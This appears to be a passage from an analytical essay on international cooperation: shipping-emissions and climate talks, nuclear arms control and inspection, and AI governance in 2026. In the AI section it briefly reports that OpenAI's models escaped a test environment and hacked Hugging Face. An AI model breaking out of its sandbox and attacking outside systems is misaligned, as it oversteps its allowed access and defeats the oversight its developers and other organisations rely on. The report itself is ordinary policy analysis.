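Threats explain only part of the result. China, India and Kenya had all voted for the draft in April and backed the delay in October. Delegates from Dominica and Papua New Guinea told Dialogue Earth that more expensive shipping would raise prices in countries that import much of what they need, and that nobody had decided how the fund would distribute its money. A research group at University College London estimated that the transition could raise transport costs by about 5 per cent in 2028 and at least 20 per cent by 2035. Pacific islands had instead wanted a flat levy on all emissions, and Vanuatu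 had abstained in April because it thought the framework too weak.

The IMO can adopt rules by vote, but states with more than half of the world's registered tonnage can overturn a decision by objecting in writing, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework* (2025). This gives great weight to countries such as Liberia, which registers a large share of the world's ships and opposed the Net-Zero Framework.

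By spring 2026 the framework seemed to have recovered. In a count reported in the Ammonia Energy Association's *MEPC84*, researchers at University College London found that most member states again accepted it as the basis for talks. But the adjourned session never reconvened, and when the IMO's environment committee met in London from 30 November to 4 December, it approved only the outline of a weaker package. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) explains that the two sets of limits would start out identical and diverge at an unspecified date. Shipping companies could also meet their obligations by investing in clean shipping projects and keeping the returns, an option based on an idea from a group including Saudi Arabia and Iraq. The rules would take effect in 2029 at the earliest, and ships would have to comply from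 2030.

The IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, defended the decision not to hold a vote. He argued that forcing the issue and losing unity would make the rules harder to carry out (Gao, 2026, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*). Tonga's delegation thought the new text merely postponed the main disputes to the next meeting, in April 2027.

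In Fearon's model, the state that loses least from no deal can hold out longest and tends to get its way. The United States was in that position, but it rejected any compulsory charge and proposed a voluntary reward scheme instead, so it was not really holding out for better terms. The quarrel over the fund is better evidence for his argument, because Dominica and Papua New Guinea wanted cleaner shipping but would not commit until they knew who would get the money.

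### The latest summit and the court

The annual UN climate summit, which decides by consensus, met in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026. It ran two days over and ended without its planned political declaration. In *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, Chatterjee and Kung (2026) blame the European Union, which they say had threatened to walk out unless the text mentioned a transition away from fossil fuels. They wrote for the Third World Network, an advocacy group that usually sides with developing countries. Many developing countries were willing to accept the declaration, though they were unhappy with the money on offer and with the EU's border charge on carbon-intensive imports. Governments also failed to agree on how the convention should make decisions in future. *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*, in Hürriyet Daily News,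 reports that they settled 36 other agenda items. One was a new board, on which developing countries will keep a majority, for the fund that helps countries adapt to climate change.

Some of the countries that gained least from these talks have turned to the courts. Vanuatu led a campaign for the UN General Assembly to ask the International Court of Justice what states owe each other on climate change, and in July 2025 the court answered unanimously. It held that a government does not have complete freedom over its Paris target, which must reflect its highest possible ambition. It also held that customary law requires all states, even those outside the climate treaties, to prevent significant harm to the climate. A state that breaches its duties may have to pay compensation if the injured country can prove a sufficient causal link between the breach and the harm.

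The opinion therefore restored, as law, some of what negotiators had given up to get a deal in Paris. It is advisory, however, and a country can bring a case against another only if both have accepted the court's jurisdiction. Neither the United States nor China accepts it in advance. After the shipping talks failed in December 2026, Tuvalu's foreign minister said that the islands were willing to "bring the fight elsewhere", possibly to the same court. But governments that see judges read duties into a loosely worded treaty may insist on even looser wording in future negotiations.

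### Whether Paris did better than a binding treaty

Defenders of Paris say that it achieved more than a binding treaty would have, because no binding treaty that included the large emitters was available. The figures partly support them. When governments adopted the agreement, projections put warming by the end of the century at 3 to 3.5°C. In November 2025 the UN Environment Programme projected 2.8°C under existing policies and 2.3 to 2.5°C if every country met its pledge. The countries that stayed in Kyoto met their targets for 2008–2012, some by buying credits and some because communist-era industry had collapsed. But global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by more than 40 per cent between 1997 and 2012, mostly in countries that Kyoto did not bind.

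The Paris Agreement's share of the improvement since 2015 is much less certain. Solar panels and batteries became far cheaper, largely because China built them on an enormous scale for its own industrial reasons. The UN Environment Programme attributes about 0.1°C of the latest revision to its warming projection to changes in method, and it expects the American exit to cancel about another 0.1°C. Emissions reached a record 57.7 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent in 2024, 2.3 per cent more than the year before. Reviewing pledges did not raise contributions in Barrett's experiment, which is another reason for caution about crediting the agreement.

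The Paris Agreement was probably the best agreement that governments would have signed in 2015. Partial success is worth having on climate change because every tonne a country avoids emitting reduces the damage a little. The same design would do much less in Bostrom's pandemic case, where a single country that did not cooperate could endanger everyone.

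## Military rivalry, inspection and the failure of nuclear control

Agreements about weapons are harder to reach than the free-rider model suggests, because each government must also consider what its rival could do with any advantage it gained. A government that gives up its weapons while a rival secretly keeps a few may lose a war, which is more serious than the money it would lose by keeping climate promises that others break.

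### When a rival gains more

The American political scientist Joseph Grieco argued in 1988 that states care about relative gains, meaning what a state gains compared with its rivals. No higher authority protects them, and a partner today may be an enemy in ten years. He wrote the value of an agreement to a state as

U = V − k(W − V)

where V is the state's own gain, W is its partner's gain and k measures how much the state minds a gap between them. Suppose a treaty is worth 10 to one country and 14 to its rival. If k is 1, the treaty is still worth 6 to the first country. If k is 3, it is worth −2, and the country will refuse a deal that would have made it better off. Grieco expected k to be higher between enemies than between allies. The rival could close the gap by handing over 2, but it is much harder to split a lead in weapons than a sum of money.

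In 1991, Duncan Snidal and Robert Powell each narrowed the argument that concern over relative gains blocks cooperation. Snidal showed that it does so mainly when only two states matter. If two countries out of ten make a deal worth 10 to each of them, both pull ahead of the other eight, so even a government that cares only about its ranking has a reason to sign. Powell argued that a gap in gains matters only if the state that is ahead could use it to attack without suffering unacceptable losses. If war would ruin both sides, each can tolerate the other gaining more.

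By these tests, relative gains should be a minor obstacle to agreements on climate change but should have been a major one to agreements on nuclear weapons in 1946, when only one of the two great rivals had the bomb. Powell's argument also implies that a treaty abolishing nuclear weapons would bring back the conditions in which a small lead is dangerous, because those weapons are a large part of what makes war between great powers ruinous.

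Rivalry can also give states a reason to sign arms control agreements. In *The Purposes of Arms Control*, Maurer (2018) lists advantage over rivals as a goal of arms control, alongside disarmament and stability, and finds that the Nixon administration pursued all three at once when it negotiated the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences.

Even two governments that both want to disarm face a commitment problem, in which a deal that would benefit both fails because one cannot be trusted to keep it once its position improves. Two rivals cannot destroy all their weapons at the same instant, so whichever goes first is temporarily vulnerable to the other, which may then break a promise it made sincerely when the two were equal. A state that gives up a lead runs the same risk. Unlike a free-rider, a state that breaks its word at the right moment may leave nobody strong enough to punish it. Negotiators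 usually respond by dividing disarmament into steps, but they must then agree on the order.

### The Baruch Plan

In January 1946 the American secretary of state, James Byrnes, set up a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to work out how the world might control atomic energy. David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power authority, chaired the committee's panel of five consultants, which included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. The panel wrote *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), better known as the Acheson–Lilienthal Report.

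The consultants thought it unrealistic to rely on a simple ban, even one backed by inspection. If countries could legally run plants that made bomb material, inspectors would have to work out what each government intended to do with it. The consultants proposed instead that an international Atomic Development Authority own or lease the world's uranium and thorium and run every dangerous plant. Anyone else running such a plant would be breaking the rules, whatever its stated purpose. The authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that if the system collapsed and governments seized the plants on their soil, no country would have a large head start.

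The scheme had a technical flaw. The consultants hoped to "denature" nuclear fuel so that countries could burn it in power stations but could not easily make bombs from it. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, note that denaturing was speculative even then and has not worked since.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal to the new twelve-member UN Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch kept the authority but gave private industry a larger role in mining and refining. He also added enforcement, which the consultants had left out. In his speech of 14 June, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he called for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of any state that held a bomb illegally, seized one of the authority's plants or obstructed its work. The five permanent members of the Security Council would lose their veto over such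 punishment. Baruch argued that there would be no time for debate, because a government that seized a plant might have a bomb within twelve months.

The authority would have had more power over great powers than any institution that exists today. Its staff would have run plants on their soil and had a monopoly on research into atomic explosives, and a majority could have voted to punish them. But it would have had no army, so other states would have had to carry out the punishment.

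The American plan would come into force in stages. The authority would begin by surveying the world's uranium and thorium. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the whole system of control was working. Five days after the United States presented this plan, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. The N.Z. Press Association's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy* reported that his plan began with a treaty banning the weapons.

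| | American plan | Soviet plan |
|---|---|---|
| First step | Create the authority and survey raw materials | Ban the production and use of atomic weapons |
| Existing bombs | Disposed of once controls are working | Destroyed within three months |
| Control | An authority that runs all dangerous plants | Two committees, to share information and prevent harmful uses |
| Punishment | International, with no veto | Under each state's own laws, with the Security Council veto kept |

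The Soviet position moved a little that autumn. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's papers, describes a cable of 7 November in which the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, proposed permanent international control with special inspection bodies. Stalin approved it two days later. But the inspectors would have worked within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

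On 30 December 1946, ten members of the Commission approved a report based on Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946), cabled home that evening that Gromyko had objected that the control system was not clearly under the Security Council, the change to the veto amounted to rewriting the UN Charter, and a ban should have come first. The report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it. Talks continued into 1948, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

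### Why it failed

One explanation for the failure is that each side's plan required the other to give up its advantage first. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union's only bargaining strengths were America's ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. The American plan required it to reveal both before the United States decided whether to continue. The Soviet newspaper *Pravda* asked why the Americans could go on making bombs through most of the process. The United States, meanwhile, was sending its soldiers home and counted on the bomb to offset the Soviet army in Europe. The Soviet plan, presented by Gromyko, would have required it to destroy its bombs within three months in return for a ban that nobody could properly check.

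A second explanation is that neither government wanted a deal. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. In Washington, many officials thought that the American monopoly gave them leverage and would last for years. They underestimated Soviet science and knew very little about their own arsenal. Zaidi and Dafoe describe a January 1946 war plan that assumed the air force had 196 atomic bombs, when the country had about seven. They conclude that by mid-1946 both sides were negotiating mainly for propaganda.

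Others blame Baruch, who made the veto his central issue although Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought it hardly mattered. They reasoned that if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war with it whatever the Security Council's rules were. Soviet officials also doubted that an international authority would be neutral. One of their scientific advisers predicted that it would in practice be American, and the United States and its allies did dominate the UN at the time.

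Zaidi and Dafoe think the plan faced so many obstacles that better diplomacy would not have saved it. They can imagine success only in a very different world, such as one where the two powers were equally strong or Stalin had died in 1945. They also warn that this is a single case and that historians know much less about Soviet decisions than about American ones.

The evidence about Stalin is the strongest. If he would have refused any plan, the order of its steps cannot have been decisive. But Gromyko's explanation was that Stalin understood Truman would not give up atomic weapons either. Any Soviet leader would have faced that commitment problem.

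### What inspectors see

States often refuse inspections thorough enough to expose cheating immediately, even though such inspections would remove the need to trust a rival. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) attributes this refusal to the military information that inspections can reveal. Inspectors who can see enough to detect cheating may also learn where to aim weapons, what the army lacks and how the ruler is guarded. The inspected state therefore has reason to fear that a rival with this information might prefer to attack.

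Their model has one state that could arm in secret and another that watches it. Leaving out the discount on future gains, the first state will keep its promise if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitors catch one that hasn't yet succeeded. S is the most the deal can offer the state for complying, G is how much better off the state would be with new weapons than if it were caught, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the state's expected loss from cheating, and the right side is its expected gain.

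Suppose S is 10, G is 30 and k is 1. Suppose also that any inspection good enough to catch more than half of all cheating would reveal so much that the other side would rather attack than keep the deal.

| Chance that a secret effort succeeds | Detection needed to deter it | Is there a safe deal? |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 11 per cent | Yes |
| 20 per cent | 38 per cent | Yes |
| 30 per cent | 71 per cent | No |

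In some cases, both states would be better off with an arms control deal, but any inspection that would satisfy one would endanger the other. The faster a state could build a weapon, and the more it would gain by having one, the closer the inspection has to be. This is why Coe and Vaynman expect a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons to need less monitoring than a limit of zero, where a few hidden bombs would matter far more.

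"Why Arms Control Is So Rare" tests its argument about inspection on arms races that account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships because these took years to build and spies could watch the work. They never agreed to limit armies or aircraft, because checking those limits would have required inspectors. Britain resisted inspection partly because it would have revealed how weak its forces were. Its naval chiefs worried about exposing the "bareness of the cupboard", since France was relying on Britain for protection against Germany.

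During the Cold War, the superpowers relied heavily on satellites to verify arms control. A proposed missile freeze failed in 1964, but they agreed on limits in 1972, when each could count the other's silos from space. The 1987 treaty abolishing land-based intermediate-range missiles needed inspectors because the launchers were small and mobile. The United States first demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept them itself. The two sides settled for much narrower access, including a factory sensor that could detect whether a missile was of the banned type without revealing details of the others. Soviet leaders had meanwhile concluded that their generals were hiding incompetence more than military secrets. Vaynman argued in a 2026 book that political change inside a country can enable arms control by making rivals less sure what to expect.

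In Iraq, the most striking case, Saddam Hussein had ended his weapons programmes by 1996 but kept inspectors out of his palaces and away from the office that had hidden the weapons. That office also handled his personal security, and the United States was trying to have him overthrown. Recordings captured after the 2003 invasion show his officials discussing the danger that inspections posed to the regime. Washington took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. Coe and Vaynman conclude that there would have been no war without this trade-off between proving disarmament and protecting the regime. The recordings cannot establish this, because the American government had made regime change its policy in 1998 and had other reasons for wanting Saddam gone.

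A government that plans to cheat will also claim to be protecting innocent secrets, so its public explanation of its motives is weak evidence. The evidence for the theory is stronger where officials gave the same reason in private, as they did in Britain and Iraq.

A global body could send inspectors everywhere and have them report only whether each state had complied. Coe and Vaynman accept that this would work in principle, but both sides would have to trust the inspectors to report cheating and keep everything else to themselves. States have some reason to doubt that inspectors would keep secrets, since the CIA reportedly placed its own people in the UN inspection teams in Iraq.

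### Germs, gas and uranium

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans a class of weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it and then ran the largest germ weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of staff. In 1995 members began to negotiate a protocol that would have required them to declare certain laboratories and factories, and would have allowed visits to those sites and investigations of suspected breaches. On 25 July 2001, when the draft was about 200 pages long, the United States announced that it would not support the protocol, even with amendments.

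The American negotiator, Donald Mahley, objected that the visits would be too weak to catch a cheat and yet would put biodefence work and company secrets at risk. Someone can grow a weapon from a small vial in the same equipment that makes vaccines and then clean up quickly, so visits would have to be frequent and intrusive to find anything, which would expose more secrets. Six weeks later, the *New York Times* revealed that the American government did have secrets to protect. To study the threat, it had built a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet and a small production plant made of commercial parts.

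The trade-off is only part of the explanation. Britain and other European countries had large drug companies and biodefence laboratories too, but were willing to accept the draft. President Bush's administration also rejected the Kyoto Protocol that year and announced that it would leave the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, so it would probably have disliked any protocol of this kind.

The United States had accepted inspections for chemical weapons four years earlier. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, international inspectors watched members destroy more than 70,000 tonnes of declared weapons. The United States was the last to finish, in 2023. Inspectors also visit ordinary chemical plants. Any member can request a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory, but the host may cover equipment, switch off computers and negotiate over which rooms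 the inspectors enter. Congress also let the president refuse an inspection on grounds of national security. No government had requested a challenge inspection by 2025. Syria joined in 2013 but kept some of its weapons and used nerve gas again in 2017.

Most of the world has also accepted the IAEA's nuclear inspectors. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, states without nuclear weapons let the agency account for their nuclear material. The five recognised nuclear powers have no such duty, which has caused lasting resentment. At first, inspectors mostly checked material that governments had declared, and Iraq ran a secret bomb programme alongside the plants they visited. After the programme was discovered in 1991, the agency drew up a stronger agreement, which about 140 states have brought into force. It lets inspectors visit undeclared places, usually at 24 hours' notice,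 but a state may still shield sensitive equipment. Brazil, for example, put panels in front of its centrifuges.

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) offers two measures for comparing these cases: how easily inspectors can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how deeply the technology is built into armed forces and the civilian economy. Inspectors need to see more when the uses are hard to tell apart, and they learn more about unrelated activities when the technology is deeply built in. Bomb material comes from large, slow and fairly rare plants, and an army needs nerve gas by the tonne. Germs, however, can be grown almost anywhere, in buildings that companies and armies want to keep private.

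The states that joined these treaties also had less to give up. Most members of the NPT had already decided against building a bomb, and the United States had begun destroying its chemical weapons before the Chemical Weapons Convention came into force. American chemical companies helped to test inspection methods and lobbied for ratification, because the convention restricts trade in some chemicals with countries outside it. Drug companies had no such reason to accept inspections. A trade penalty like the one Nordhaus wants for climate change therefore had modest success with chemical weapons, but the great powers did not need those weapons.

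Coe and Vaynman find the same pattern in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, under which inspectors closely monitored reactors and centrifuge plants but not the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, including some that the IAEA had been inspecting. Iran then suspended cooperation with the agency, and some of its officials accused it of passing information to Israel. Western intelligence services had known about the main sites for years, so the bombing does not show that inspections revealed them. Still, any government deciding whether to admit inspectors will have noticed that inspected sites were bombed.

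### The record up to 2026

Mutual fear later made possible some nuclear agreements that had been out of reach in 1946. Hatz's (2025) review, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reports one view that the NPT became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading. The last treaty limiting the superpowers' own arsenals, New START, came into force in 2011, capping each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and allowing 18 inspections a year. Hosts could cover the warheads on a missile so that inspectors could count them without learning how they were built.

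Inspections under New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. When President Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty in 2023, he complained that the West wanted to inspect Russian bases while helping Ukraine attack them with drones. A country at war has more to fear from inspectors, though Putin also had other reasons to put pressure on Washington that year.

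New START expired on 5 February 2026. Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reports that Moscow had offered to keep the treaty's main limits, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. Negotiations on one had not begun by September, when the Kremlin's spokesman commented on how long they would take (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). In November the American, Russian and Chinese leaders met in Shenzhen and agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), from a Russian state outlet. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that the three countries are now due to hold talks.

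China has resisted a three-way treaty, and Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms* (2026) cites China's smaller arsenal as a factor. China had about 600 warheads in 2025, while the United States and Russia each had around 4,000 in their military stockpiles. A freeze at those numbers would make China's inferiority permanent, and equal limits would require the other two to give up their lead. Disarmament reverses Snidal's point about outsiders, because China gains relative to the United States and Russia if they cut their arsenals, even if it does nothing.

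The NPT's members opened their latest review conference in New York on 27 April 2026, less than three months after New START expired. They can adopt a final document only by consensus. In 2015 they failed to agree on one because of a dispute over plans for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, and in 2022 Russia alone blocked the text because of passages on a Ukrainian nuclear power station that its troops had occupied. Even a unanimous document would not give anyone the right to inspect the nuclear powers' arsenals, since the treaty only requires those states to negotiate on disarmament in good faith.

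Members of the Biological Weapons Convention returned to verification in 2022, when they set up a working group to strengthen the treaty. They asked it to finish before the next review conference, due by 2027, and by the end of 2025 if possible. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system. Software might help to spot suspicious purchases or research, but inspectors would still have to enter a laboratory to check what was in its fermenters. The convention has only a support office in Geneva with a handful of staff.

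## Artificial intelligence: why the leading powers keep control

No country has a monopoly on advanced AI like the one the United States had on the atomic bomb in 1946, but American companies make the leading systems and Chinese companies are their closest rivals. Where a country ranks in AI explains much of its government's attitude to international control.

### What a lead is worth

A government that leads in AI expects a global body to limit its freedom of action. An authority that could hold back the most advanced AI would mostly hold back American companies, and anything its inspectors learned might reach China. President Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that "We're leading now over China by a lot" and promised to keep it that way, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). He called proposals for international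 oversight a "globalist scheme", according to Roytburg's *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (2026).

The State Department had taken the same position in June. Christopher Landau, the deputy secretary of state, spoke of dispelling the "myth of AI global governance", both at the UN and in a new organisation led by China, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). Two days earlier, his colleague Jacob Helberg had criticised UN support for countries that want to build their own AI industries. Helberg argued in *The Digital Sovereignty Trap* (2026) that such countries would only copy last year's technology, while American firms stayed alone at the frontier and kept the profits. He instead offered them a place in Pax Silica, an American-led coalition of trusted partners.

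Countries without leading AI companies give up much less by accepting limits on the most advanced systems, and an international body would give them a say over technology they depend on and worry about losing access to. On 12 June the American government barred foreigners from Anthropic's most advanced models on national security grounds, and Anthropic abruptly suspended access to them worldwide. The European AI Forum, an industry group, responded with *No Surprise, No Wake-Up Call* (2026), which demanded an emergency summit on European self-reliance. Within a week, leaders of the G7 group of rich democracies were discussing a "trusted partners" scheme to give other countries access to American models, according to News Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). A government that gets access this way needs a global body less but depends on Washington's goodwill.

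Governments sometimes propose international control of a technology even when they lead in it. The United States proposed the Baruch Plan when its nuclear lead was greatest, though on terms that preserved the lead until controls were working. President Biden's government was also ahead in AI, and in 2023 it joined China and 26 other countries in a declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park in England. But it never offered to put American companies under an international authority, and from 2022 it restricted sales of advanced chips to China. The lead probably explains why no American government has offered binding international control of AI. Trump's hostility to much weaker UN bodies has more to do with his own politics.

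### What governments and companies have asked for

On 21 September 2026, the day before Trump's speech, the leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission published a joint statement on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems. Eleven of the countries were European, and the others included Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa. The statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), asks companies to accept mandatory testing before releasing a model and governments to share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when AI crossed certain capability thresholds. The leaders did not propose giving this institution the power to forbid anything.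 Even so, neither the United States nor China supported the statement, and Britain and France were not on the original list.

Two American chief executives, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, then asked the Security Council for more cooperation than their own government wanted. OpenAI had disclosed in July that its models had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI software. Amodei had published an essay on 12 September asking AI companies to slow down, and Altman had backed it. At the Council on 23 September, Altman called for international standards, fast incident reporting and secure channels for sharing safety problems. Amodei said the risks were too big for any one company to manage.

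Both men promised to slow down if they saw a threat, but ABC News points out that both companies released new models in the week after their first calls for restraint. The releases don't prove the men insincere, since a company that waits alone may lose customers to one that doesn't. Even a sincere executive therefore has reason to want a rule that binds everybody. The requests to the Council would also have required little of their companies, because most concerned sharing information.

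China's government speaks more favourably of the UN. In October 2023 it supported talks within the UN on an international institution to govern AI. In July 2026 it submitted a paper to a UN meeting on digital security. *China calls for equal AI sovereignty via position paper to UN* (Tao and Sun, 2026), in the state-run *Global Times*, describes the paper, which backs a global system for testing the cybersecurity risks of large AI models. But the paper also objects to technological monopolies and asserts every country's right to choose its own path in AI and its own products. A government could cite that right to refuse an inspector. China also has its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries founded in Shanghai that month.

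China's position suits a country in second place in AI. UN rules might restrain the United States, and an organisation that China founded gives it influence over countries that American companies serve poorly or not at all. Its support for UN oversight may still be genuine, but it has not yet had to decide whether to admit foreign inspectors to its own AI companies.

Trump and President Xi Jinping have made more progress with each other than either has with a larger group. They agreed in May to start a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). After three days of talks in Washington in September, they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents. The summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Such a channel could stop one government from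 mistaking an accident for an attack, and it requires no inspections or limits on what the two countries build. Chinese state media and commentators were suspicious even of these talks, saying that Washington had asked for them because it feared China was pulling ahead, according to Asia Times (2026).

The main development since then was a declaration that the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed in Paris on 9 November with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signatories promised a common framework for testing frontier models and a public store of results that are safe to publish. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) also commits them to safety standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognise, so each government would keep control of its own rules.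 The original signatories did not include the American or Chinese government, Google or any Chinese company. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacked teeth, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026).

### A promise that rivals have reason to doubt

A leading state could try to reassure its rivals without a global body by promising never to use its advantage against them. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask what would make such a promise believable. They consider a case in which AI gives the United States a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning that it can get its way in every area of power indefinitely. They doubt that this is technically possible, but if China or Russia feared it, either might attack first, even at the risk of nuclear war.

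This is the commitment problem again, and AI makes it worse in two ways. The promise has to hold after the United States is far stronger, when penalties that would hurt today might be trivial. It also has to hold if the country's leaders change, since a later president may want different things and power may change the current one.

Patell and Guest model the problem as a game. The leader is either restrained, in which case it gains nothing from dominating its rival, or aggressive. The rival does not know which, and must decide whether to attack before the leader becomes too strong. Suppose each side would lose 20 in a war, the rival would lose 50 if dominated, and an aggressive leader would gain 100 by dominating. A rival certain of being dominated would attack, because it would lose less in a war.

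If the rival sees a 60 per cent chance that the lead will become decisive and a 50 per cent chance that the leader would then abuse it, its expected loss from waiting is 0.6 × 0.5 × 50, or 15, so it waits. For this reason Patell and Guest think restraint is more practical than it first appears. The United States would need to remove only enough doubt to make waiting look better than war.

Even that much doubt would be hard to remove. If a restrained leader gave up 10 as a gesture of goodwill, an aggressive one would do the same because it would expect to gain 100 later, so the rival would learn nothing from the gesture. A penalty for breaking the promise works better, since a restrained leader never incurs it. But in this example the penalty would have to be at least 100 to stop an aggressive leader, and somebody would have to impose it on a country that no longer had an equal.

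Patell and Guest suggest combining several remedies, because none is likely to be enough alone.

| Remedy | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Limits in American law | The president must consult Congress before a first strike, and tell it more about covert action | Voters may not punish a broken promise to an enemy |
| AI that respects sovereignty | Developers write the principle into the document that sets out how their AI should behave | Training does not make AI follow such documents reliably |
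| Chips kept abroad | American companies use the chips remotely, and the host country can seize or destroy them if the promise is broken | A much stronger United States might take them back by force |
| Weapons that can only defend | Built-in locks prevent a first strike | Rivals must be sure that there are no unlocked weapons |
| Automatic penalties | Evidence of an American first strike shuts down important American assets | Either side may try to fake or hide the evidence |

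They call the last three speculative and think it very unlikely that the United States would accept them today. They find a partial precedent for automatic penalties in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. If a party reported a serious breach, UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025. The sanctions returned on paper, but Russia and China refused to recognise them. If great powers can ignore an automatic penalty on Iran, an automatic penalty on the United States would have to work without anyone's cooperation.

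The measures that would most reassure a rival would also take the most control away from the United States. Putting chips under foreign control, or letting outsiders check for hidden weapons, would reduce US sovereignty about as much as joining a global body would. A global body that ran the most powerful AI itself would still have to convince every country that it would not abuse that advantage.

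### What the UN's AI bodies may do

The UN General Assembly created two bodies for AI in August 2025. One is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve in a personal capacity. It reviews existing research and publishes a yearly report on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, which may inform policy but not prescribe it. The panel cannot enter a laboratory, require a company to hand over data or stop the release of a model.

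The panel can still warn governments. In September 2026 it said that safeguards were "unravelling" after the attack on Hugging Face, according to *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), written for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI. The United States had opposed even this limited role. When the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against.

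The other body is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting open to every UN member, with companies, researchers and campaigners also taking part. It first met for two days in Geneva in July 2026, and its two chairs produced a non-binding 18-page summary. The chairs of the next session, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, should work towards "common understandings". According to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), the main difficulty is that including every country, which gives the Dialogue its legitimacy, also makes it hard to agree on more than the minimum. The General Assembly excluded military AI from both bodies' work, so neither deals with the uses that rival powers fear most.

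### An atomic energy agency for AI

Some people want an institution with much more power. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asked governments to ban the most dangerous uses and behaviours of AI and enforce those bans. They wanted an agreement by the end of 2026, according to MLex's *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders, politicians, laureates* (2025). Governments had not reached an agreement by early December.

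Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI had suggested a model for such an authority in 2023. They thought the world would eventually need something like the IAEA for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The agency would inspect any project above a set level of capability or computing power, and could restrict how companies used the resulting AI. This proposal went much further than what Altman asked of the Security Council three years later.

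The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that expects superintelligence to kill everyone if companies build it with current methods, published a draft treaty in November 2025. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that banned anyone from using more than 10²⁴ calculations to train a model, roughly a twentieth of what OpenAI is thought to have used for GPT-4, released in 2023. Members would have to register any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, a leading AI chip in 2023, and keep it where inspectors could monitor it. The treaty would also ban research that brought superintelligence closer.

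In 2023, the political scientist Robert Trager and colleagues made a milder proposal. Under it, an international organisation would leave companies to national regulators and certify whether each country's regulation met a common standard. Members would refuse imports that relied on AI from uncertified countries and stop selling those countries specialised chips. The penalty resembles Nordhaus's tariff on countries outside a climate club. It could put pressure on a country that buys its chips and AI from others, but much less on the United States.

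Both proposals depend on how far AI resembles the things that nuclear inspectors already monitor.

| | Material for nuclear weapons | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| What inspectors can count | Kilograms of uranium and plutonium | Chips and data centres, but not copies of a model |
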